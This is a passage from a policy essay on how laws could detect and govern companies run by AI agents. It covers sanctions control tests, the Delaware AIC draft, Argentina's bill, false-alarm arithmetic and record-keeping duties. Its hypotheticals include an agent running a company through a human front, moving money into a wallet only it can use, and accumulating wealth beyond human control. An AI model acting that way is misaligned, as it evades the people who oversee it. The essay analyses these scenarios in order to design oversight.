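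Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) quotes Jennifer Urban, who chairs the agency, describing the revised rules on automated decisions as "cut to the bone". Supporters of stronger rules told LAist that employers could now escape by claiming that their software only advises a human. This would be harder than the criticism suggests, because a reviewer counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. But companies first judge for themselves whether their reviewers meet this standard, as employers do under New York's hiring law.

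Some commenters told the California Privacy Protection Agency that the definition was still too broad. Others feared that removing the term "artificial intelligence" would let companies claim that their systems were AI and therefore exempt. The agency rejected both arguments. The second fails because the definition covers any technology that replaces human decision-making.

California's formula would not solve the problem at Marram. If a legislature extended it from decisions about people to purchases, it would cover version A, where the agent orders stock by itself, and probably version B, because nobody can analyse a £160,000 contract in four seconds. But it might not cover version C if the woman there spent an hour on each contract and had formal authority to refuse. A formula that excluded nine in ten Californian businesses could still cover the two honest versions of Marram and miss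 version C, which is a front.

### Putin and every company in Russia

British sanctions freeze the assets of listed people and of any company they own or control. Under one test, a person controls a company if he holds more than half of its shares or votes, or can appoint most of its board. A second, much wider test covers anyone who could reasonably be expected to get the company's affairs conducted as he wishes, "by whatever means", if he chose to. The wider test helps officials reach people who hide behind relatives or trustees, but it could also cover a head of state who can intimidate almost anyone.

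The Court of Appeal faced that possibility in *Mints v National Bank Trust* (2023). Russia's central bank owned nearly all of National Bank Trust, which was suing the businessman Boris Mints and members of his family in London over an alleged conspiracy. The family wanted the court to halt the case, arguing that Vladimir Putin and the central bank's governor, both on the sanctions list, controlled the bank. The court let the case continue because sanctions did not prevent it from giving judgment for a sanctioned claimant. But Sir Julian Flaux also considered the question of control and agreed with the family. He accepted that, on this wording, Putin might control every company in Russia. He thought the government and Parliament should amend the regulations if that result was absurd.

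His remarks on control were not binding, because the court had decided the appeal on another ground, but businesses soon tried to use them. In *Litasco v Der Mond Oil and Gas Africa* (2023), decided about six weeks later, a buyer argued that it could not lawfully pay for oil because Putin controlled the seller, a Swiss subsidiary of the Russian oil company Lukoil. Mr Justice Foxton disagreed, reading the test as covering influence that a listed person already has over a company, not influence he could acquire. Putin could perhaps bring Litasco under his control, but there was no evidence he had done so. National Bank Trust was different because it belonged to an arm of the Russian state.

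*Hellard v Rossiysky Kredit Bank* (2024) concerned Russian banks in liquidation that were owed money by a bankrupt businessman. The judge distinguished control by legal right from control in fact, and control that a person has now from control he might have later. He looked for evidence that Putin controlled these particular banks, instead of inferring it from Putin's general power over Russia, and did not find enough. The British government had issued guidance rejecting any presumption that Putin controls private Russian companies.

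A similarly worded law on AI would invite similar arguments. One update to a laboratory's model could change the advice that a thousand retailers receive. If the ability to get its way is enough for control, the laboratory might control all thousand. On Foxton's reading, officials would need evidence that the laboratory already had influence over a particular retailer's affairs. His reading would also exclude an agent that could gain access to Marram's bank account only by persuading the shareholder to hand over the password.

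His reading is less clear for an agent that has the password but has never misused it. The agent could empty the account today without acquiring anything more, but it has paid only what the shareholder approved. It would have control under the American rule on foreign investment, which counts power "whether or not exercised". A British court that required existing influence could reasonably decide either way.

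*Litasco* also shows that private parties, as well as officials, might use a broad definition. If a law made it illegal to pay an AI-controlled company, a customer who owed Marram £50,000 could refuse to pay by claiming that an AI runs it. Marram would then have to defend its management in court to collect an ordinary debt. Courts can narrow a definition after a few such cases, but the companies involved bear the cost.

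### Two hundred false alarms for every real case

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if the thing being tested for is rare enough. Nobody knows how many companies AI agents direct, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose AI agents direct 100 of a country's 1,000,000 companies, and a test catches 95 per cent of those 100 but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 999,900. The test would flag 95 companies correctly and 19,998 wrongly, so only about one in 211 flagged companies would be directed by an AI agent.

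An error rate of 2 per cent is probably optimistic. In *Development Securities*, three courts considered the same Jersey directors after a ten-day hearing with witnesses, and the second court disagreed with the other two.

The number of false alarms would also rise as more companies use AI for ordinary business. If a quarter of companies use AI and the test flags only those that do, wrongly flagging 2 per cent of all companies means wrongly flagging 8 per cent of AI users. If half of all companies came to use AI and the test still wrongly flagged 8 per cent of them, false alarms would double to about 40,000, even if the number of fronts stayed the same.

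A legislature could leave out small companies. Suppose the law covers only companies with assets of more than £1 million. That leaves 50,000 companies, including 80 of the 100 AI-directed ones. The same test then flags 76 companies correctly and 998 wrongly, so about 7 per cent of the flags are right. This improvement depends entirely on assuming that AI-directed companies are unusually large. If they were the same size as other companies, only five would be above the threshold, and the share of correct flags would stay below 0.5 per cent.

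The legislature could also treat a flag as a reason to investigate a company before any other action is taken against it. Suppose that, of the flagged companies, an inspector correctly identifies 90 per cent of those directed by AI and wrongly classifies 1 per cent of the others as AI-directed. The table shows the results with and without the size threshold, rounded to whole companies.

| Method | Correctly identified | Wrongly identified | Share that is correct |
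|---|---|---|---|
| Test alone | 95 | 19,998 | 0.5% |
| Size threshold and test | 76 | 998 | 7% |
| Test and inquiry | 86 | 200 | 30% |
| Size threshold, test and inquiry | 68 | 10 | 87% |

The inquiry improves accuracy more than the threshold does, but it takes far more staff time. At 20 hours per company, investigating all 20,093 flagged companies would take about 400,000 hours, or roughly 240 inspectors working full-time for a year. The threshold would cut the number of companies to 1,074, which 13 inspectors could handle, but the law would then miss 32 of the 100 AI-directed companies, compared with five under the test alone. A legislature might accept that if it is worried about a few very rich agents, but it should not if it is worried about thousands of small companies acting together, because each of them could stay under the threshold.

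These figures also depend on the inspector finding evidence the test did not use. If the test flags owners who approve payments within seconds, and the inspector only reads the same approval logs, the honest owners will fail again. The inspector needs to find out who receives the profits, whether the owner can disconnect the agent, and whether the owner notices a harmful proposal planted among the others. The shareholder in version B of Marram would pass on the first two points, and the signatory in version C would fail on the first.

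The harm from false alarms depends on what happens to flagged companies. If each of the 20,093 must complete a registration form that costs £100 in time, the total is about £2 million, or £21,000 for every AI-directed company on the register. A government might well pay that for a list of companies to watch. But if banks froze the accounts of all flagged companies, 19,998 honest businesses might be unable to pay their staff.

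A rule that people can follow normally forbids some harmless conduct. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, repeats the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's example of a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. The limit forbids some safe driving, but drivers and the police can apply it more easily than an instruction to drive safely. The article's example of harmful overreach is the American law against unauthorised access to computers. Read literally, that law would make criminals of hundreds of millions of people who share passwords or look at social media at work. Courts narrowed it, but only after prosecutors had charged several people for breaking a website's terms or an employer's rules.

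A federal appeals court warned that "ubiquitous, seldom-prosecuted crimes invite arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement". A ban on AI control could have the same effect. If it covered 20,000 companies and officials had time to pursue only 500, they could choose those whose owners had annoyed them.

A larger share of the test's flags would be correct if AI-directed companies became common. If 10,000 of the million companies were AI-directed, the same test would flag 9,500 of them correctly and 19,800 other companies wrongly, so almost a third of its flags would be correct.

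## Drafting choices that do not depend on one dividing line

A legislature could avoid most false alarms by letting owners declare that an AI agent runs their company. A draft law in Delaware, where Quinn says nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered, works this way. Owners would have to apply for the status, so officials would not need to detect which companies AI agents run. Other drafting choices keep some kind of test but make less depend on it.

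### Delaware's artificial intelligence companies

*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, a Delaware House of Representatives draft dated 2 June 2026, would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), which has one owner, called the member, and an AI agent as its manager. It defines an AI agent as software that makes autonomous decisions and pursues "specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision or intervention".

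To form an AIC, the future member files a certificate stating that an AI agent manages the company and conducts its business. The certificate names the member and describes the company's purpose, and the signer affirms under penalty of perjury that it is accurate. It does not name the agent, so it stays accurate when the member changes models.

The tests for control of an asset excluded software because they used the word "person". The Delaware draft avoids this with one line providing that "person" includes an AI agent wherever the word refers to the manager. An agent can therefore manage an AIC without becoming a legal person for any other purpose.

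The member keeps ultimate control. She can change the agent's structure, abilities and training, read all the company's records, and dissolve the company at any time. The agent may decide when to pay out profits, but it can pay them only to her. If she dies or goes bankrupt, she stops being the member, and an AIC without a member must wind up. Under IFRS 10's reasoning, the agent would be her representative, so a human or an ordinary company controls an AIC even though an AI manages it.

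The member must be a human or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or limited liability company. One AIC cannot be the member of another, which prevents agents from owning each other's companies directly. But the draft does not expressly prevent an AIC from buying an ordinary company that then becomes the member of a second AIC. During the planned trial only organisations could apply, so at least one other organisation would sit between each AIC and any human.

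The draft also includes a rule meant to keep the label accurate. If an AIC loses its agent, the member must run the company herself and appoint a new agent within 30 days. After 30 days without one, a creditor or a state official can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve the company.

None of this applies to an ordinary company whose owner hands everything to an agent without telling anyone. If Marram were in Delaware, the shareholder in version A could choose to apply to run it as an AIC. In version B she approves every proposal, which is routine supervision at least in name, so her agent would probably not fit the definition. The signatures in version C would probably exclude the agent too, and the man behind it would not apply anyway, because an AIC could pay its profits only to its registered member. Declared status therefore covers almost no honest business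 by mistake, but it misses people who want to hide what they are doing.

It could also attract owners who only pretend that an AI is in charge. The draft protects the owner from liability for what an adequately funded AIC does, even if she used the company as her instrument. An owner who makes risky decisions herself would therefore have a reason to record them as the agent's. She would lose the protection if she used the company for fraud, and the draft requires her to sign a record of each action she takes. But an injured customer would have to prove that a decision in the agent's records was really hers.

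### The case for the draft and its critics

In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that a ban on autonomous companies would fail and that these companies would move offshore if they had no legal form. They say a legal form would make an AI system "legible to law" and give injured people a company to sue. They propose a 30-month test in which a committee of officials, lawyers and technologists would choose the participants. Each AIC would have to tell the businesses it deals with that the state does not endorse it.

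Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay both have an interest in the plan. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would chair the committee. Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework. Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", according to Spotlight Delaware. Company taxes and fees already supply about a third of those revenues.

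Nay has argued since 2023 that several states' laws do not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company. If Nay is right, the claim that AICs would bring such companies into the open is weaker. An owner who can already use an ordinary limited liability company has little reason to choose a form with minimum capital, a $1,000 annual tax and a signed record of every action. The draft's principal author, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive is protection from liability, but he compared it to the protection any limited liability company offers. The chance to escape some state regulations during the trial may attract more applicants.

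The protection may also be weaker than it looks. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether an AIC would shield its owner as intended. One reason for doubt is in the draft itself, which requires an AIC's assets to exceed its debts by a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State, and requires the member to add money whenever necessary to maintain this. Suppose the minimum is $100,000 and an AIC has assets of $700,000 and debts of $500,000. If its agent causes $5 million of harm, the debts rise to $5.5 million. Read literally, the draft then requires the member to contribute another $4.9 million, and lets creditors enforce that duty. A court might avoid this result by applying the section that says members are not liable for the company's debts, but a cautious investor would not want to rely on that.

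Other critics think the shield is too strong. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called it excessively generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). On 26 October James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement, and warned that his inquiry could lead to federal legislation. In his news release, which Targeted News Service carried, he also complained of a lack of transparency. Quinn raises the same concern, because the draft exempts many records of the trial from Delaware's freedom of information law. The inquiry may not last, since the committee's incoming chair is the Democrat Robert Garcia, according to Sprunt's *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* (2026).

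As of 19 November, nobody had introduced the draft in Delaware's General Assembly. Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027. The draft would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each chamber because it imposes a tax.

### Argentina's companies without shareholders

Argentina's government sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 that would replace the country's 1972 general companies law. The bill would let companies do business through algorithms or AI agents, without employees, as long as they put "Automated" in their names, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. If only companies without employees must use this label, a company could avoid it by hiring one person, and Andon Market, which has shop staff, would not need it.

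The bill also recognises decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, whose rules run as programs on a blockchain. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) describes the people these organisations would still need.

| | Delaware draft | Argentine bill |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | One member, a human or an organisation | Human shareholders are optional |
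| Label | "Artificial Intelligence Company" or "AIC" in the name | "Automated" in the name of companies run by AI agents |
| Humans required | A representative of the member, as a contact | For a DAO, a legal representative and a promoter, plus a compliance officer where money-laundering rules apply |
| Who pays if the company cannot | Usually nobody, if the company had enough capital | For a DAO, the promoter, without limit, for obligations at formation |
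| Duration | Expires after 36 months unless legislators extend it | Part of the general companies law |

The DAO's legal representative acts for it whenever the law requires a person's signature. The woman in version C of Marram does much the same job. The bill would make her role official, so a creditor would at least know her name, but still couldn't tell from her signature who makes the decisions.

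President Javier Milei argues that limited liability is a precondition for companies whose AI systems exercise independent judgement, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. He also says a defined legal category would make them easier to regulate. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that removing an accountable human creates the kind of liability gap that company law exists to prevent. Experts who spoke to the news agency EFE used a harsher phrase, "laboratory of artificial impunity", which EFE quotes in the title of *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026).

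The Senate was debating the bill in June, according to Perfil's *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* (2026), and the bill had not become law by late September. A separate bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also provides for automated companies and DAOs, but its title includes human responsibility and it has rules for identifying real owners.

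### AI companies inside human ones

In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) proposes two layers of companies. AI systems would run operating companies, each with a fixed purpose, under a holding company that humans control and that bears ultimate liability. Brensing, whose AGI Rights Project campaigns on the legal position of AI, is preparing a pilot with limited companies in the EU. The A-corp that Arbel and colleagues propose also has human owners but needs no second company above it.

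The second company, a holding company above Marram, would make it easier to check who is in control. Marram makes 120,000 decisions a year, but the holding company might make only a dozen, such as setting the purpose, replacing the agent and spending the dividends. A law could require real human review of those twelve and let the agent run the candle business. The shareholders in versions A and B could comply in a few days a year, so the law would wrongly catch fewer honest owners. But the woman in version C could own the holding company instead of owning Marram directly and sign twelve documents a year as the agent directs, and she would be harder to catch because there would be fewer signatures to examine.

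The holding company's liability may also be worth little. If it owns nothing except its shares in a bankrupt operating company, an injured customer gains nothing by suing it. The law would have to require the holding company to keep other assets, or make its human owners liable.

Legal forms like these could help AI systems acquire control lawfully. Brensing cites the law professor Lynn LoPucki, who argued in 2017 that entities run by algorithms would help people evade responsibility and commit crimes, and would undermine democratic control. LoPucki wanted the law to stop algorithms from setting up such entities without adequate human oversight. Brensing replies that fixed purposes, open records and the ability to reverse the arrangement would build trust gradually, whereas exploiting gaps in the law would provoke a ban.

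The strength of LoPucki's objection depends on whether the new legal form leaves a human who can take the money. At present Marram's agent has to rely on a woman who could empty the bank account. An AIC's agent would be no safer, because the member could dissolve the company, pay its debts and keep the rest. But in a company with no shareholders, there may be nobody entitled to the balance. The agent would then have a lawful name, enforceable contracts and no owner who could take its money. LoPucki's objection is therefore much stronger against the Argentine bill than against the Delaware draft.

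Delaware's form could still increase the number of companies that AI agents run. A bank that refuses to open an account for a company without a human manager might agree if the company has a state certificate. The draft also sets no limit on how many AICs one member can own, though during the trial each new product or service would need its own application.

### Presumptions from listed facts

Declared status misses owners who don't declare, so a legislature also needs a way to reach them. It could use a rebuttable presumption of AI control, based on a list of facts that officials can check. What the presumption covers would depend heavily on which facts are listed, as four possible ones show.

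| Fact | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent has access to the bank account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humans approve most payments within seconds or not at all | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Most of the profits go to someone who is not a shareholder | No | No | Yes |
| No shareholder or director can disconnect the agent | No | No | Yes |

If access to the bank account were enough to trigger the presumption of AI control, the law would miss fewer fronts, but every owner who lets software pay the bills would have to rebut the presumption. The shareholder in version A could respond with her instructions to the agent, and the one in version B with proof that she keeps the profits and can disconnect the agent, while the woman in version C would have to explain why the money goes to someone else's sister.

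A better rule would require both access to the bank account and one of the last two facts. Nobody in Versions A and B would then have to prove anything. The rule would still catch some innocent people, such as a father who gives Marram's profits to his daughter, but he could easily show that he chose her. It would miss the loyal follower who keeps the profits and the password but always does what the agent advises.

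The statute should also require evidence that the agent could not have written itself, such as the bank's logs.

The Delaware draft presumes that an agent intended its actions and their reasonably foreseeable consequences, and that it knows whatever it can derive from its training. This helps with the gap Petrin identified, where liability for a harm requires an intention that nobody had, because a court could attribute the agent's presumed knowledge to the AIC. A legislature could adopt these presumptions without deciding whether a human or the agent controls the company.

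### Size thresholds and exemptions

A size threshold reduces false alarms but misses small AI-controlled companies. It does not help to distinguish Marram's three versions, which are all the same size. Whether a company meets the threshold depends on how the law measures size. Marram has £200,000 in the bank but commits £24 million a year, so a £1 million threshold would exclude all three versions if it applied to cash and include them all if it applied to spending.

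A legislature worried about agents accumulating wealth should measure assets, including any that the agent holds outside the company, while one worried about agents influencing markets should measure spending. In either case, the law should combine the totals for companies that share an agent and a bank login.

A single threshold also gives owners a strong reason to stay just below it. Duties that increase in steps would weaken that incentive. For example, a company with £1 million might file a form, while one with £10 million would also need an outside audit.

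Exemptions for particular industries are riskier. Robo-advisers and investment funds are already regulated, so exempting them would remove many false alarms with little loss of oversight. But an exemption for all regulated financial firms would also cover some of the companies best placed to hold wealth for an AI agent, and a front company might buy such a firm for its licence.

### A human who answers regardless of control

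Knobel's proposal for an accountable human in every company avoids the question of control. Brensing describes a related idea from the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who would require that a responsible human always be identifiable behind an AI agent. Under either rule, nobody could escape responsibility by proving that the AI made the decision.

This kind of rule misses fewer cases than a test of control, because every company has to name somebody. Its main error is holding people responsible for harm they could not have prevented. Brensing objects that responsibility becomes a formality when the person who bears it has no real authority. The owners in versions A and B have that authority, so the rule treats them fairly. In version C, the rule holds the woman responsible, and she may deserve some of the blame for lending her name, but it does not hold the man responsible unless she identifies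 him.

The rule might at least make fronts more expensive, though people with little to lose would still sign cheaply. Suppose the woman is paid £20,000 a year and faces a 2 per cent chance each year of a £500,000 claim. That adds £10,000 a year to her expected costs, so she should ask for £30,000. But if she owns only £15,000, she can lose no more than that, so her expected cost falls to £300 a year.

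A legislature could solve this by requiring the named human to carry insurance. An insurer would then want to know who can stop the agent and how much the agent can spend, because the insurer could lose its own money by accepting a careless answer. Honest owners would also pay premiums, so the requirement should probably apply only above a size threshold.

### Records and a power to stop the agent

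A law could also require every company whose agent can spend more than a set amount to keep records and be able to stop the agent. Under the Delaware draft, an AIC's agent must document each of its actions in a signed record, participants must keep their records for two years after leaving the trial, and applicants must swear that they have the technical ability to terminate the agent.

These duties apply regardless of who is in control, so no company can escape them by adding a human or fall under them because an official misjudged its owner. Officials get evidence they would otherwise lack, so they miss fewer cases. However, many ordinary businesses would have to keep records that nobody reads.

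Marram would produce 120,000 records a year, but an inspector would not need to read them all. If 1 per cent of the agent's proposals were harmful, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The inspector could then check whether anybody had stopped the harmful proposal. Two years is a short time to keep such records, given how long the tax residence cases took.

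A demonstration that a director can stop the agent is stronger evidence than a sworn statement. The law could require a director to disconnect the agent from the bank once a quarter while an official or an auditor watches. The owners in versions A and B would pass. The woman in version C would fail unless the man gave her the password, and she would then be less of a front because she could use it to take over the company.

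The demonstration would not show whether an owner ever wants to stop the agent, so an owner who loyally follows the agent would pass easily. It would also come too late if the agent had already moved the money into a wallet only it can use. The law would need to limit such transfers separately.

### One definition for the register and another for the ban

A legislature can use different definitions in different parts of a law. It could use a broad definition for registration, such as any company whose AI agent has access to more than £100,000, and a narrower one for a ban, such as an agent that no human can stop and that chooses who receives the money. Honest owners who fell under the broad definition by mistake would only have to complete paperwork.

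All three versions of Marram would have to register, and none would fall under that ban, because even in version C the man can still switch the agent off. If the legislature also wanted to punish fronts, it could add a separate offence of concealing who controls an agent or who receives its profits. That offence would clearly cover version C but not versions A and B, whose owners would have nothing to conceal.

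Using two definitions may lead owners to see the register as a list of suspects. An owner unsure whether the ban covers her company would have a reason not to register, and the register would then omit the companies officials most want to find. The law could reduce that fear by barring prosecutors from using an owner's truthful registration as evidence that she broke the ban.

The form should ask the owner for facts instead of whether an AI controls her company. It could ask who can disconnect the agent, how much the agent can spend in a day, who received last year's profits and who chose those recipients. The woman in version C would have to name the man and his sister or make a false statement. A bank statement showing payments to the sister could prove that the woman had lied, and no court would need to decide who controlled Marram.
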